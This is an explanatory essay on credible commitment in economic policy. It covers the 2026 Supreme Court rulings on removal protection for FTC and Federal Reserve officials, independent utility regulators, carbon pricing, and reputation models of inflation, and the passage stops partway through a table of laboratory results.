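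For-cause removal protection allows an official to be dismissed only for stated or serious reasons, not for policy disagreement. It is weak if almost anything counts as a reason. Roberts writes that any real or alleged misstep could then become a pretext for removing a governor, who would have this in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". He adds that "nothing could be more corrosive" of the Federal Reserve's independence.

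The threat can therefore change policy even if the president never dismisses anyone. Suppose the government in the running example could dismiss its conservative banker on a pretext, and she wanted above all to keep her job. She would choose the inflation rate the government wanted, and people would expect 2 percent again instead of 0.4 percent. Some officials would rather lose their jobs than give in, but wage bargainers cannot know in advance which ones. This interference would also be harder for outsiders to detect than a dismissal, because the votes would look like the officials' own judgement.

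### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court first upheld removal protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Hoover had appointed William Humphrey, who used the post to attack what he saw as socialist propaganda and oppressive regulation. President Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Roosevelt gave no reason in his one-line letter. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

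The justices unanimously ruled for the estate. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, the Court had held that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. Justice George Sutherland distinguished the FTC by describing its work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Even this victory shows a weakness in the protection, because Roosevelt got his vacancy and the government lost only some back pay. A president who wants different decisions may readily accept that loss.

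Congress relied on the ruling to create many more agencies, but the Court gradually weakened it. In 1988 the justices acknowledged that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. In 2020 they struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The final challenge came from Slaughter. Trump wrote in her dismissal letter that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of misconduct. She won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, but the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her while it considered the case, then ruled against her six to three.

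Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it for him so that voters know whom to hold responsible. In his account, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out an act of Congress against private parties. The FTC does this when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. Roberts concluded that little was left of *Humphrey's Executor* and overruled what remained.

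The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Court left open whether judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can also be removed at will, and did not directly address lower-ranking officials.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of a "bait and switch". Congress had given these agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents could not direct them by threatening dismissal. The agencies now have those powers without that protection. Congress could take the powers back, but as Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in a concurring opinion, a president would probably veto the attempt, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses. A legislature that delegates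 to limit the executive can therefore end up strengthening it if a court later removes the safeguards and leaves the rest of the law in place.

### Trump v. Cook

The question in Cook's case was whether a president could get round the protection by giving a reason. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had named two houses as her main home in mortgage agreements signed two weeks apart. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent a letter dismissing her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. Cook denies the allegations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*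 (2026).

A district court ordered the board to keep Cook in office while she challenged her dismissal, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The administration accepted that the law limiting dismissals was constitutional and that policy disagreement alone was not cause for dismissal. But its three arguments would have left little of the law's protection if the Court had agreed with them.

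The administration first argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause, which would have left a governor unable to challenge even an absurd reason. It also argued that cause included any concern about an official's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. A determined president could nearly always find such a concern. Finally, it argued that courts could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit and could only award back pay later. The Humphrey case shows that back pay would do little to deter a president. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four.

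Roberts also thought Cook defined cause too narrowly by limiting it to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the office. He instead set a "substantial threshold", which he did not define precisely. He said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows that she is unfit for the post or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

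Justice Thomas, dissenting, considered the accusation ample cause for removal. Cook helps to regulate banks, and he argued that such alleged deceit would justify removing even a bank's loan officer. He also argued that courts should presume a president's stated reasons to be valid. This argument has some force, because protection against pretexts can also keep a dishonest official in office. But a president could use true accusations as pretexts too, by investigating only the governors who voted against him. If judges could never question whether his stated reasons were his real ones, governors would still have reason to fear voting against him.

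The Court decided the case on a narrower ground. The president had not given Cook notice and a chance to respond, and Roberts held that the law required both. At a minimum, she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline. Written arguments would be enough. This requirement slows a dismissal and forces the president to state his case, but he can meet it easily and then try again to remove her.

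Trump soon did. By 7 August 2026 the White House had demanded a response from Cook, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). Black Information Network's *Trump Tries Again To Remove Lisa Cook After Supreme Court Blocked Firing* (2026) reports that by late August she was arguing that the allegations provided no legal grounds for firing her. The June ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true or whether, if true, they would be serious enough to justify removing her. Until courts decide how serious such allegations must be, other governors cannot be sure how much protection they have.

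### Whether the two rulings conflict

*Slaughter* forbids removal protection for officials who exercise executive power, and the Federal Reserve's governors appear to exercise a good deal of it. They write rules for banks, impose fines and ban individuals from the industry. Roberts justified treating the Federal Reserve differently on historical grounds, placing it in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States.

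Dissenters in both cases found this unconvincing. Thomas rejected the comparison with the early banks and thought *Slaughter* should apply to the Federal Reserve too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the rulings and asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Sotomayor agreed that the Federal Reserve should be independent, but could not see why the founders' fear of political interference justified protecting only agencies connected with monetary policy.

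Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Federal Reserve's position is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because only Thomas declared its removal protection unconstitutional. Barrett, Gorsuch and Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have decided that question because the administration had not raised it. A future challenge could therefore depend on justices who have not yet given a final view.

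The exception also has uncertain limits. Roberts noted that the ruling did not allow Congress to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, so Congress cannot count on protecting other regulators by moving their work there. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*.

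### How long a safeguard lasts

A promise backed by removal protection lasts only as long as the courts and the legislature uphold that protection. The wording of the law is a poor guide to whether they will. Thomas notes that "for cause", the phrase in the Federal Reserve Act, is the weakest form of removal protection, weaker than the wording that covered the FTC. Yet the Federal Reserve's protection survived and the FTC's did not. Congress could repeal the words "for cause" by an ordinary law. It deleted them by accident in 1933 and did not restore them until 1935.

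The durability of a legal safeguard matters most for long-term promises. A safeguard that will probably survive the year is enough to influence a one-year wage agreement, but someone buying a thirty-year bond has to consider what judges and legislators might do to it over the next three decades. The FTC's removal protection lasted 91 years after *Humphrey's Executor*, then ended within sixteen months of the dismissals that tested it.

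The European Central Bank has firmer protection because its independence rests on a treaty. The treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from governments and commits governments not to try to influence it. Members of its executive board serve single eight-year terms. The European Union's Court of Justice can remove them for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job, but only at the request of the bank's own governing bodies. The heads of the national central banks, who also vote on the bank's interest rates, have similar protection and can appeal to the same court.

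That court applied the protection in a case much like Cook's. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority suspended Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the head of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery. The following year the Court of Justice annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. Latvia could not pack the court, where each member state has only one judge, or change the rule by itself, because a treaty change needs every member state's consent. That requirement also makes badly designed rules hard to correct. To control monetary policy without the others' agreement, a government would have to give up the euro, which would be far more disruptive than dismissing a governor.

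## Independent regulators outside monetary policy

A government that breaks its promise to the owner of a power station can benefit for decades, because the owner can't move the station, whereas surprise inflation benefits a government only until the next wage agreement. Governments have often tried to reassure such investors by letting an independent regulator set prices.

### A plant that cannot be moved

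Suppose a power station costs 100 to build, lasts ten years and costs 5 a year to run. Ignoring interest, its owner must charge 15 a year for the electricity to break even, of which 5 covers running the station and 10 recovers the cost of building it. The government promises a price of 15, and a company builds the station. The government can then cut the price to 6. The company will keep the station running, because it still earns 1 a year more than the running costs and would earn nothing if it closed. Consumers save 9 a year, and the company recovers only 10 of the 100 it spent on building.

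Investors foresee the cut, so they don't build. If consumers valued the electricity at 20 a year, they lose the 5 a year they would have gained at the promised price. Spiller and Tommasi (2004) point out in *The Institutions of Regulation* that borrowing doesn't help. If the company goes bankrupt, its lenders take over the station and face the same choice, so they too would keep it running at a price of 6. Lenders foresee this and refuse to lend.

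A government can also take a company's money without changing its prices, for example by requiring unprofitable investments or extra hiring. In 1999 the company Azurix paid almost $440 million for the right to run a large water system in the Province of Buenos Aires. Azurix said the provincial government then broke several written commitments, including one on how prices would adjust. The company gave up the system within about two years and sought international arbitration.

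Spiller and Tommasi argue that utilities are unusual because they combine investments that owners can't reverse, few suppliers in each place, and customers who are nearly the same people as the voters. Steel mills are also hard to move, but few voters pay attention to the price of steel.

Investors can protect themselves, but at a cost to consumers. If the company expected the price to fall to its running cost after four years, it would need 30 a year until then. Argentina raised telephone prices well above international levels before it privatised its telephone companies, and afterwards went back on parts of their licences. Investors can also choose equipment they could sell elsewhere. If half the value of the new power station were movable, the owner would sell that half if the government pushed the price below about 10. Spiller and Tommasi think this helps explain why private companies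 in Eastern Europe built mobile networks before fixed lines, even though mobile service cost more in the long run. If no one invests, the government has to build and own the plant itself.

### What restrained governments in five countries

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that privatised companies could perform well under very different regulatory procedures, as long as something prevented arbitrary government action. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not take place.

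Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992), recounts that after Jamaica's independence in 1962 the government wanted to replace the telephone company's licence, which assured it a rate of return, with a commission on the American model. By the early 1970s the commission was holding prices so low that private utilities stopped investing, and the state eventually took them over. When Jamaica privatised its telephone company again in the late 1980s, it wrote the terms into a detailed licence, which the government could not change by itself because Jamaican courts treated licences as contracts.

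American regulatory commissions work under courts that review their decisions and a legislature that the president seldom fully controls. Jamaica copied the commission model without those conditions. Spiller and Tommasi argue that where one party controls both the executive and the legislature, a regulator cannot resist the government, which can rewrite its powers or abolish it. Britain's Labour government, for example, merged the electricity and gas regulators over the electricity regulator's objection. British utilities had better protection from their licences, which contained the limits on their prices. The regulator could change a licence against a company's wishes only if a separate competition authority agreed. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute this system's credibility to the British courts'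 tradition of upholding contracts.

Independence can also endanger investors if a regulator's mandate is vague. Spiller warns that such a regulator could bankrupt a company even when the government wants it to survive. Precise rules avoid this but are hard to adapt. A Chilean law of 1982 fixed the real return used in setting electricity prices at 10 percent, whatever happened to interest rates. Jamaica's licence gave Cable & Wireless a long monopoly that mobile telephones soon made hard to justify. The government had to negotiate an end to the monopoly, and the first competing mobile network did not open until 2001.

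Broader comparisons give mixed results. Wallsten found that privatisation combined with an independent regulator was associated with more telephone capacity. But Estache and Goicoechea (2006) found that in 2003 more developing countries had an independent regulator than had private companies in their local telephone networks, while in developed countries the reverse was true. They conclude that a country can attract private operators without a regulator, and that having one doesn't guarantee that the country will let them in. Their counts don't measure how much the operators invested, and Wallsten's correlation could arise because governments serious about reform make several changes at once. Neither result contradicts Levy and Spiller, who would expect a regulator's value to depend on the country's courts and legislature.

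### Tying a successor's hands

Governments may also insulate an agency because they expect to lose the next election. The political scientist Terry Moe developed this argument around 1990, and Murray Horn later took it up. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (De Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Moe's remark that a winning group can design an agency as it likes but "does not own what it creates". Its opponents may soon control the agency and use it for other purposes. The group therefore writes detailed instructions into the law, hires professionals who will defend their autonomy, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. These measures also restrict the group while it is in power, and Moe thought they produced agencies that nobody would design for efficiency alone.

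A government with this motive trusts its own future conduct and would keep full control if it expected to stay in office. The two motives therefore lead to different designs.

| Question | To reassure investors | To bind successors |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the agency resist? | The present government as well as later ones | Mainly later governments with other aims |
| Whom should the government appoint? | People with nothing to gain from breaking the promise | People who share its own aims |
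| Where should insulation be strongest? | Where investment is hard to reverse | Where successors would most like to change policy |
| What if governments change more often? | More insulation | More insulation up to a point, then less |

To illustrate the last row with an invented example, suppose an insulated agency benefits a party by 1 unit in each year its opponents govern and harms it by 1 unit in each year it governs itself. Over ten years, a party that expects to govern for nine would lose 8 units by creating the agency, while one that expects to lose office soon and govern for only three would gain 4. If two parties alternate every year, neither gains anything overall. De Figueiredo's model similarly predicts that when one side is much weaker at elections, only that side will insulate its programmes, during its rare periods in power. If the sides are evenly matched, they may instead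 tacitly agree to leave each other's programmes alone.

Moe doubted that insulating agencies could work in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can simply repeal the protections. But Steven Vogel's history of British telephone reform describes Conservative leaders in the 1980s as keen to have regulators that Labour could not easily take over. They may have thought that even weak protection would slow down a successor government.

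### The evidence from European regulators

In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) tested only the first motive, the need to reassure investors. He scored the formal independence of 33 regulators in seven countries and five sectors from 0 to 1, using criteria such as terms of office, dismissal rules and budget control. As he expected, economic regulators were more independent than regulators of food safety and medicines. But countries more open to trade and foreign investment did not have more independent regulators, which counts against Majone's claim that economic interdependence drives delegation.

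*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) tested both motives on 106 regulators in seventeen countries and seven sectors. After adjusting for political differences between countries, it found that telephone and electricity regulators scored about 0.32 higher than regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Financial and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher than that same group. This ordering fits the first motive, since networks are the hardest investments to reverse. There were exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator, which scored 0.69 while Spain's electricity regulator scored 0.44.

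To test the second motive, Gilardi measured how often governments in each country gave way to others with different aims. Regulators were more independent where governments changed more often, but only up to a point. The first motive alone could explain the rise, because frequent changes of government also worry investors. The later decline distinguishes the second motive, but it is small. By his simplest estimate, a regulator's independence score rises by about 0.25 between the most stable country and the peak, then falls by about 0.06 in the countries where governments change most. The decline also became statistically unreliable when he used two of the three available measures of veto players separately. He had to use averages for 1960 to 2000, so he did not know how insecure a government felt when it created a particular regulator. His separate study, which followed governments year by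 year, supported the second motive.

Gilardi also found that regulators were less independent in countries with many veto players, whereas research on central banks had found the opposite. Gilardi (2007) regards this contrast as a puzzle that casts doubt on the current explanations. One possible reason is that a law can fix the terms of an investment for years, so veto players who protect the law make a regulator less necessary. No law can set interest rates well for years ahead, so monetary policy needs a decision-maker as well as protection.

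His index measures what the statutes provide, but ministers can still influence a legally independent regulator. He also stresses that a government's wish to be believed does not prove that investors believed it.

### Officials with no stake in the outcome

Delegation to reassure investors works only if the official has less reason than the politician to break the promise. *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics* (Miller and Hammond 1994) shows why this is hard to arrange. Economists had designed incentive schemes that would lead everyone in a group to act efficiently. These schemes leave a surplus, and whoever owns the surplus cannot credibly promise to run the scheme honestly, because distorting it can increase the surplus.

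Miller and Whitford argue in *Above Politics* (2016) that insulated officials can make property and contracts more secure for this reason. In the power station example, a politician who cuts the price from 15 to 6 may win votes, while a regulator on a fixed salary gains nothing from the cut. The regulator's indifference to votes is therefore useful, although it would look like a fault in most public jobs. Majone's trustee is also indifferent to votes, but Miller and Whitford extend the argument from central banks to professional officials in general.

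Insulated officials still want things that politicians control. *Above Politics* opens with Edwin Gray, who headed the federal agency regulating savings and loan associations in the 1980s. He needed Congress to pass a bill putting more money into the fund that insured their deposits. House Speaker Jim Wright wanted Gray to make a lender ease the debts of a bankrupt borrower. Gray had no personal stake in those debts, but he gave in, and Wright let the bill come to a vote.

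An official who doesn't answer to politicians might become lazy or corrupt. Miller and Whitford rely mainly on professionalism to prevent this, meaning that engineers, accountants or economists care about their profession's standards and their colleagues' respect. This safeguard is weaker where most members of a profession work for the industry being regulated.

### When the industry captures the regulator

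Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The company in the example has far more to gain from each decision than any one consumer does. The company also knows more about its own costs than the regulator does, and may offer officials their next job. A captured regulator might set the price at 20, so that the company makes 50 more than it needs over ten years and consumers gain nothing from having the station.

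A mild bias towards the company does much less harm. At a price of 16 the company builds, and consumers gain 4 a year instead of the 5 they would gain at 15. If the alternative is no power station, such a regulator is worth having, much as Rogoff's conservative banker can be even though she neglects recessions. But outsiders may struggle to distinguish a slightly generous regulator from one who allows the company far too much, because both will defend high prices as necessary for investment.

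Capture can also undermine the security it seems to give investors. Spiller and Tommasi warn that a regulator who favours a company today may favour its enemies after the next election. They cite research on the Philippines, where utility owners' willingness to invest seemed to depend on their ties to the government of the day. A company that relies on such ties has reason to take its profits quickly.

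Closer political control is a risky remedy, because a minister who can overrule the regulator when the price is 20 can also overrule it when the price is 15. American law relies more on open procedure. Agencies must announce proposed rules and consider comments from anyone affected, and courts can review the result. Spiller and Tommasi note that interest groups hold back information that would hurt them, so it helps to hear from groups that want different things. A consumer group or a large industrial customer, for example, can challenge the costs that a utility reports. These procedures slow decisions and depend on courts that can enforce them.

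Capture is also a rival explanation for why independent regulators exist. In the early 1900s, American states took over the regulation of many utilities from cities. Werner Troesken, whose research Spiller and Tommasi cite, interprets this change as protecting companies from city politicians who wanted to force prices down. But companies might also have welcomed state commissions because they expected to influence them. Companies would have supported the change under either explanation, so their support alone can't show which is right.

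### Carbon prices

Climate policy depends on investors believing that a carbon tax will last. Suppose a low-carbon power station costs 20 a year over its life, of which 5 is running cost, while a gas station costs 15. A carbon tax of 6 raises the cost of gas power to 21, so the low-carbon station is worth building. Once it is built, the government can abolish the tax. The price of electricity then falls to 15, which still covers the low-carbon station's running cost, so it keeps operating, but its owner falls 5 a year short of recovering the full cost. Investors who expect this will build the gas station instead.

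*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) lists lower energy prices, redistribution and electoral success among a government's reasons for cutting a carbon tax. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) compares the problem with monetary policy and proposes an independent agency as a remedy. Other economists have called such an agency a carbon bank.

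Britain created an independent Committee on Climate Change in 2008 but did not give it control of a carbon price. The committee advises on targets and monitors progress, while the government chooses the policies. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee has almost the opposite job, since it sets interest rates independently but has no say over its target. The climate committee can embarrass a government that falls behind, which makes a broken promise easier to notice, but it cannot stop the government from cutting a tax.

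In a thesis on this problem, Hirth finds that feed-in tariffs may be more practical than a carbon bank. A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a wind farm, for example, a fixed price for its electricity for a period of years. Like a British utility licence, it gives the investor a specific promise to defend, whereas a carbon tax is a general policy that any later budget can change. The tariff has the usual drawback of a fixed rule, because the government must keep paying existing owners the old price even if wind turbines become much cheaper.

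### American energy regulators since June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity prices and the charges for using interstate power lines and gas pipelines. It has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), they no longer have for-cause removal protection after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*. A president who wants lower energy prices before an election can now threaten to dismiss commissioners who refuse to help.

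Investors still have some protection. The law requires FERC to set rates that are "just and reasonable", and companies can challenge its decisions in court. In the power station example, judges would probably reject a price of 6, but they might accept anything between 14 and 16 because reasonable people disagree about costs. A president could press for 14, and the owner would lose 10 over the life of the station without any court finding fault. The ruling also doesn't cover state commissions, which set most household electricity prices, because it concerns the president's power over federal officials.

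The change does more damage to the second purpose of insulation. A president can no longer rely on the commissioners he appoints to defend his policies after he leaves, because his successor can dismiss them. Detailed statutes and court review still bind a successor, but long terms of office, another device Moe described alongside them, do not. A Congress that wants an energy policy to outlast the next election therefore has more reason to write it into the statute, which would leave FERC less room to adjust when fuel prices or technology change.

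## Reputation as an alternative to delegation

Governments borrow from foreigners without offering collateral, and many repay although no agency or court can make them. Barro thinks the main deterrent to default is that lenders would then expect further defaults. He adds that governments rely on reputation rather than formal rules in many areas of policy, possibly because formal rules cost too much to set up and enforce. If the fear of losing trust can also keep inflation low, a government may not need to give up control of its central bank.

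### How a year of distrust enforces a promise

The year of distrust in the discussion of Jensen's model comes from Barro and Gordon's second 1983 paper. In the running example, the prospect of that year makes a promise of zero inflation credible if the government values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year.

A less patient government can still make a more modest promise. At 0.29 percent inflation, for example, breaking the promise gains 0.98 and costs 1.96 the following year, so a government that values next year half as much as this one is just willing to keep it. If δ (delta) is the value of next year relative to this one, the lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is:

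π = λk[1 − δ(1 + λ)] / [1 + δ(1 + λ)]

When this formula gives a negative number, the government can credibly promise zero inflation. The table also shows that if people never trust the government again after a broken promise, zero inflation is credible for any government with a δ of at least 0.4.

| Value of next year, δ | Lowest credible promise if distrust lasts one year | Lowest credible promise if distrust is permanent |
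|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Barro and Gordon's own example is less favourable to reputation. They assume that each extra point of surprise inflation is worth as much as the last, whereas in the running example the benefit shrinks as output approaches the target. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the undiscounted cost of a year's distrust, so a government that discounts the future even slightly will break it. With a δ of 0.9, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is about 5 percent of the discretionary rate. They acknowledge that this result depends on the form of the loss function.

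Their model also implies that inflation rises when a government becomes less patient, as it might during a war. In a fuller version, the value of surprise inflation changes from year to year. The government then does best to deliver less inflation in quiet times than people expect, even though this hurts output. This keeps expectations low on average, so that it can inflate in an emergency without losing trust. Barro sees a similar pattern in the gold standard. Governments tended to leave gold in wartime, and he thinks their return to the old parity afterwards probably helped enforce the system.

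### Too many possible outcomes

A government with a δ of 0.5 could credibly promise any inflation rate from 0.29 to 2 percent, as long as people expect that rate and would punish a departure from it. Barro says reputation has a "bootstrap character", because the government behaves well only if people's beliefs give it a reason to, and their beliefs are correct only if it does. Barro and Gordon assume that the government announces the best of these rates and everyone accepts it. They admit they have no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust should last, though it must last for some time, because a government that could regain trust at once would face no punishment for breaking its promise.

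The threat also depends on many separate people changing their expectations together. Each wage bargainer in the model is trying to forecast inflation correctly, not to punish the government, so he should expect 2 percent after a broken promise only if he thinks the others will too. If half expect 2 percent and half forgive the government and expect zero, the average expectation is 1 percent, and the government's loss for the year is 4.17 instead of 6. Keeping the promise would have meant a loss of 4, so the punishment shrinks from 2 to 0.17.

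Patrick Kehoe and Chari worked out how far this reasoning extends beyond inflation. They call a plan sustainable if, at every date, the government's policy is the best one for society given how people will respond, and people forecast that policy correctly. Suppose the earlier example of taxing stored goods repeats every year. A government that breaks its promise and seizes all 125 units can cut its wage taxes from 125 to 25 for one year. If people then stop saving, it must raise 150 from wages instead of 125 in every later year. A patient government prefers to keep the tax on stored goods at 20 percent, so the best plan is sustainable even though nothing binds the government to it.

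Chari points out that this solution sustains the best plan only if people respond to even a small departure with a large change in their beliefs. A government might make a minor, sensible change to its tax policy and find that savers think the whole policy has collapsed. Economists can't easily warn the government beforehand, because if the threat of this reaction works, the government never breaks the plan and nobody observes how people would have reacted. Chari suggests holding an extensive public debate before any change, so that policymakers learn what people expect and people learn what the government intends.

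### Short terms of office

Sustainable plans require a future with no known end. Suppose everyone knows that a government will leave office in four years and doesn't care what happens afterwards. In the fourth year it has no reputation left to protect, so people expect 2 percent inflation whatever it has done before. Keeping its promise in the third year therefore gains it nothing, and people expect 2 percent then as well. The same reasoning applies to the second year and the first, so people don't believe the promise even at the start.

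Barro and Gordon note that an uncertain end does less damage than a known one, because it only makes the government give the future less weight. If a government values next year at 0.9 times this year but has only an even chance of still being in office, its effective δ is 0.45. With one year of distrust, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 0.39 percent, compared with zero if it were sure to stay. Governments that care about the country, or about their party's reputation, after they leave can credibly promise lower inflation than this calculation implies. Still, it suggests that reputation works worst just before an election the government expects to lose.

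### When people cannot see who is to blame

A good promise allows inflation to rise when a shock lowers output, as the ideal rule does. Reputation can support this flexible promise more easily than a rigid promise of zero inflation, because in a slump the gain from breaking the rigid promise can be more than twice the loss from a year of distrust. But the flexible promise works only if people can see the shock and check that the response was the right size.

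In 1985 the economist Matthew Canzoneri modeled a central bank that, as Stokey describes it, has private information about the velocity of money, meaning how quickly people spend it. When inflation turns out high, outsiders can't tell whether the bank responded honestly to its information or cheated. If the bank controls inflation imperfectly, they also can't tell cheating from bad luck.

People can respond by setting a limit and withdrawing their trust whenever inflation passes it. Economists borrowed the idea from Edward Green and Robert Porter's model of cartels, in which firms that see a low price don't know whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. This uncertainty makes the limit hard to set. Suppose that errors beyond the central bank's control typically move inflation by about one percentage point (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one). If the limit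 is 2 percent, an honest bank aiming for zero will pass it about once in 44 years, but a bank that cheats by aiming for 1.33 percent will pass it only one year in four. If the limit is 1 percent, the cheating bank will pass it 63 percent of the time, but the honest bank will lose people's trust about one year in six.

In this example, no limit makes zero inflation credible if distrust lasts only a year. Even the most effective limit raises the chance of punishment by about half when the bank cheats, so the bank loses at most 1 the following year by cheating, less than the 1.33 it gains now. Distrust has to last longer, but longer distrust does more harm when an honest bank triggers it by accident. Barro and Gordon therefore thought the ideal punishment would probably have a finite length once such accidents were possible.

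A central bank can reduce this problem by choosing a policy that is easy to monitor. Stokey builds on a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a bank either fixes its exchange rate or chooses how fast the money supply grows. Anyone can see the exchange rate, so an honest bank never loses trust by accident, but a fixed rate exposes the country to foreign inflation. A bank able to bind itself would choose whichever method kept inflation steadier, while one that relies on reputation may prefer the fixed exchange rate even if it makes inflation somewhat more variable.

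Openness does not always help, however. Frankel and Kartik (2015), in *What Kind of Transparency?*, study a central bank that wants too much inflation and has private information about its aims and how policy affects the economy. They find that the bank should be open about how policy works but not necessarily about its aims, because public uncertainty about its target can partly make up for its inability to commit.

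### A weak government that acts tough

People may also be unsure what kind of government they face. David Backus and John Driffill modeled this uncertainty in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), building on David Kreps and Robert Wilson's work on firms that fight new competitors to appear tough. In such a model, a tough government always delivers zero inflation. A weak government has the same aims as the one in the running example, but it may imitate a tough government for a while because inflating would reveal that it is weak.

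Suppose a government has two years left, gives the second year 0.9 times the weight of the first, and has an even chance of being tough. If a weak government would imitate a tough one in the first year, people expect zero inflation and get it, so they don't learn which kind they have. In the second year they expect 0.8 percent, the average of zero under a tough government and 1.6 percent under a weak one. A weak government then has no reason to keep pretending, so it chooses 1.6 percent and raises output by 0.8 percent. Its loss that year is 3.84, compared with 6 if people had already learned it was weak. Waiting therefore reduces its discounted loss by 0.9 times 2.16, or 1.94, which is more than the 1.33 it could have gained by inflating in the first year.

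The longer the government has left, the less likely people need to think it is tough for a weak government to deliver zero inflation this year. The next table gives the smallest probability of toughness that makes a weak government certain to do so, again with δ = 0.9.

| Years left, including this one | Chance of a tough government needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 4% |

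When the chance is smaller than this, a weak government inflates with some probability each year. A government can therefore begin with several years of low inflation and become more likely to inflate as the end approaches. Stokey mentions a similar model by Christopher Phelan in which even a greedy government may behave like a benevolent one for long periods if it is clever and patient.

This kind of reputation avoids some weaknesses of the other kind. It can survive a known end date, and it often leads to a single outcome. People also don't need to agree on a punishment, because anyone who sees the government inflate learns that it is weak and so expects more inflation.

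But the public's doubts reduce output under a tough government. In the second year of the example, a tough government delivers zero inflation when people expected 0.8 percent, so output falls 0.8 percent below normal. Observers also can't infer much from a few years of low inflation, since both kinds of government would have delivered it. Barro objected that the theory relies on personal differences between policymakers, which economists can't say much about. He and Gordon suggested that the theory might become more useful if the types represented interest groups that take turns in power and gain or lose differently from inflation.

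### Laboratory tests

Reputation can support so many outcomes that theory alone can't predict which one people will reach, so economists have paid volunteers to play these games. In *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995) tested a problem much like the tax on stored goods. A peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. The players reached significantly more efficient results when the dictator could commit to a tax.

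The same three economists reported a repeated version in 2001, in which each pair played for an unknown number of rounds. Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, report that reputation replaced commitment only imperfectly. Reputation worked better when planted beans earned a higher return, as one would expect, since both players then had more to lose if trust broke down. The setting favoured reputation in one respect, because a single peasant can punish the dictator without coordinating with anyone.

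Arifovic and Sargent's *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve* (2003) applied the test to inflation. One student set inflation, with some random error, and three to five others tried to forecast it. The experiment was partly a response to Blinder and McCallum's view that a central bank can simply choose low inflation. In three-quarters of the sessions, the players came close to the best outcome, though some later moved back towards the discretionary outcome.

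Duffy and Heinemann suspect that the timing made this success easier. In Arifovic and Sargent's experiment, policymakers chose inflation without seeing that round's forecasts, so they could not deliberately exceed them. In Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, the central banker saw the forecasts first. They recruited 536 students in Berlin, Pittsburgh and Irvine and put them in groups, usually of one central banker and four forecasters. The instructions never mentioned inflation or unemployment, and the central banker's task was to move water between two containers. After each round, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing. Forecasters earned more for accurate forecasts, and central bankers earned more for bringing both containers close to their targets.

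Average inflation would be 40 under the best policy and 80 under discretion without any reputation. Under the payoff formula, a central banker who cheated people expecting 40 would immediately gain about 533 points but lose 1,600 in each round of full distrust. Even with a one-in-six chance that there would be no next round, cheating should not have been worthwhile. Duffy and Heinemann compared seven versions of the game.

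| Version of the game | Average inflation | Central banker's payoff in early rounds, as a share of the best possible | The same in late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banker commits before the forecasts | 45 | 87% | 92% |
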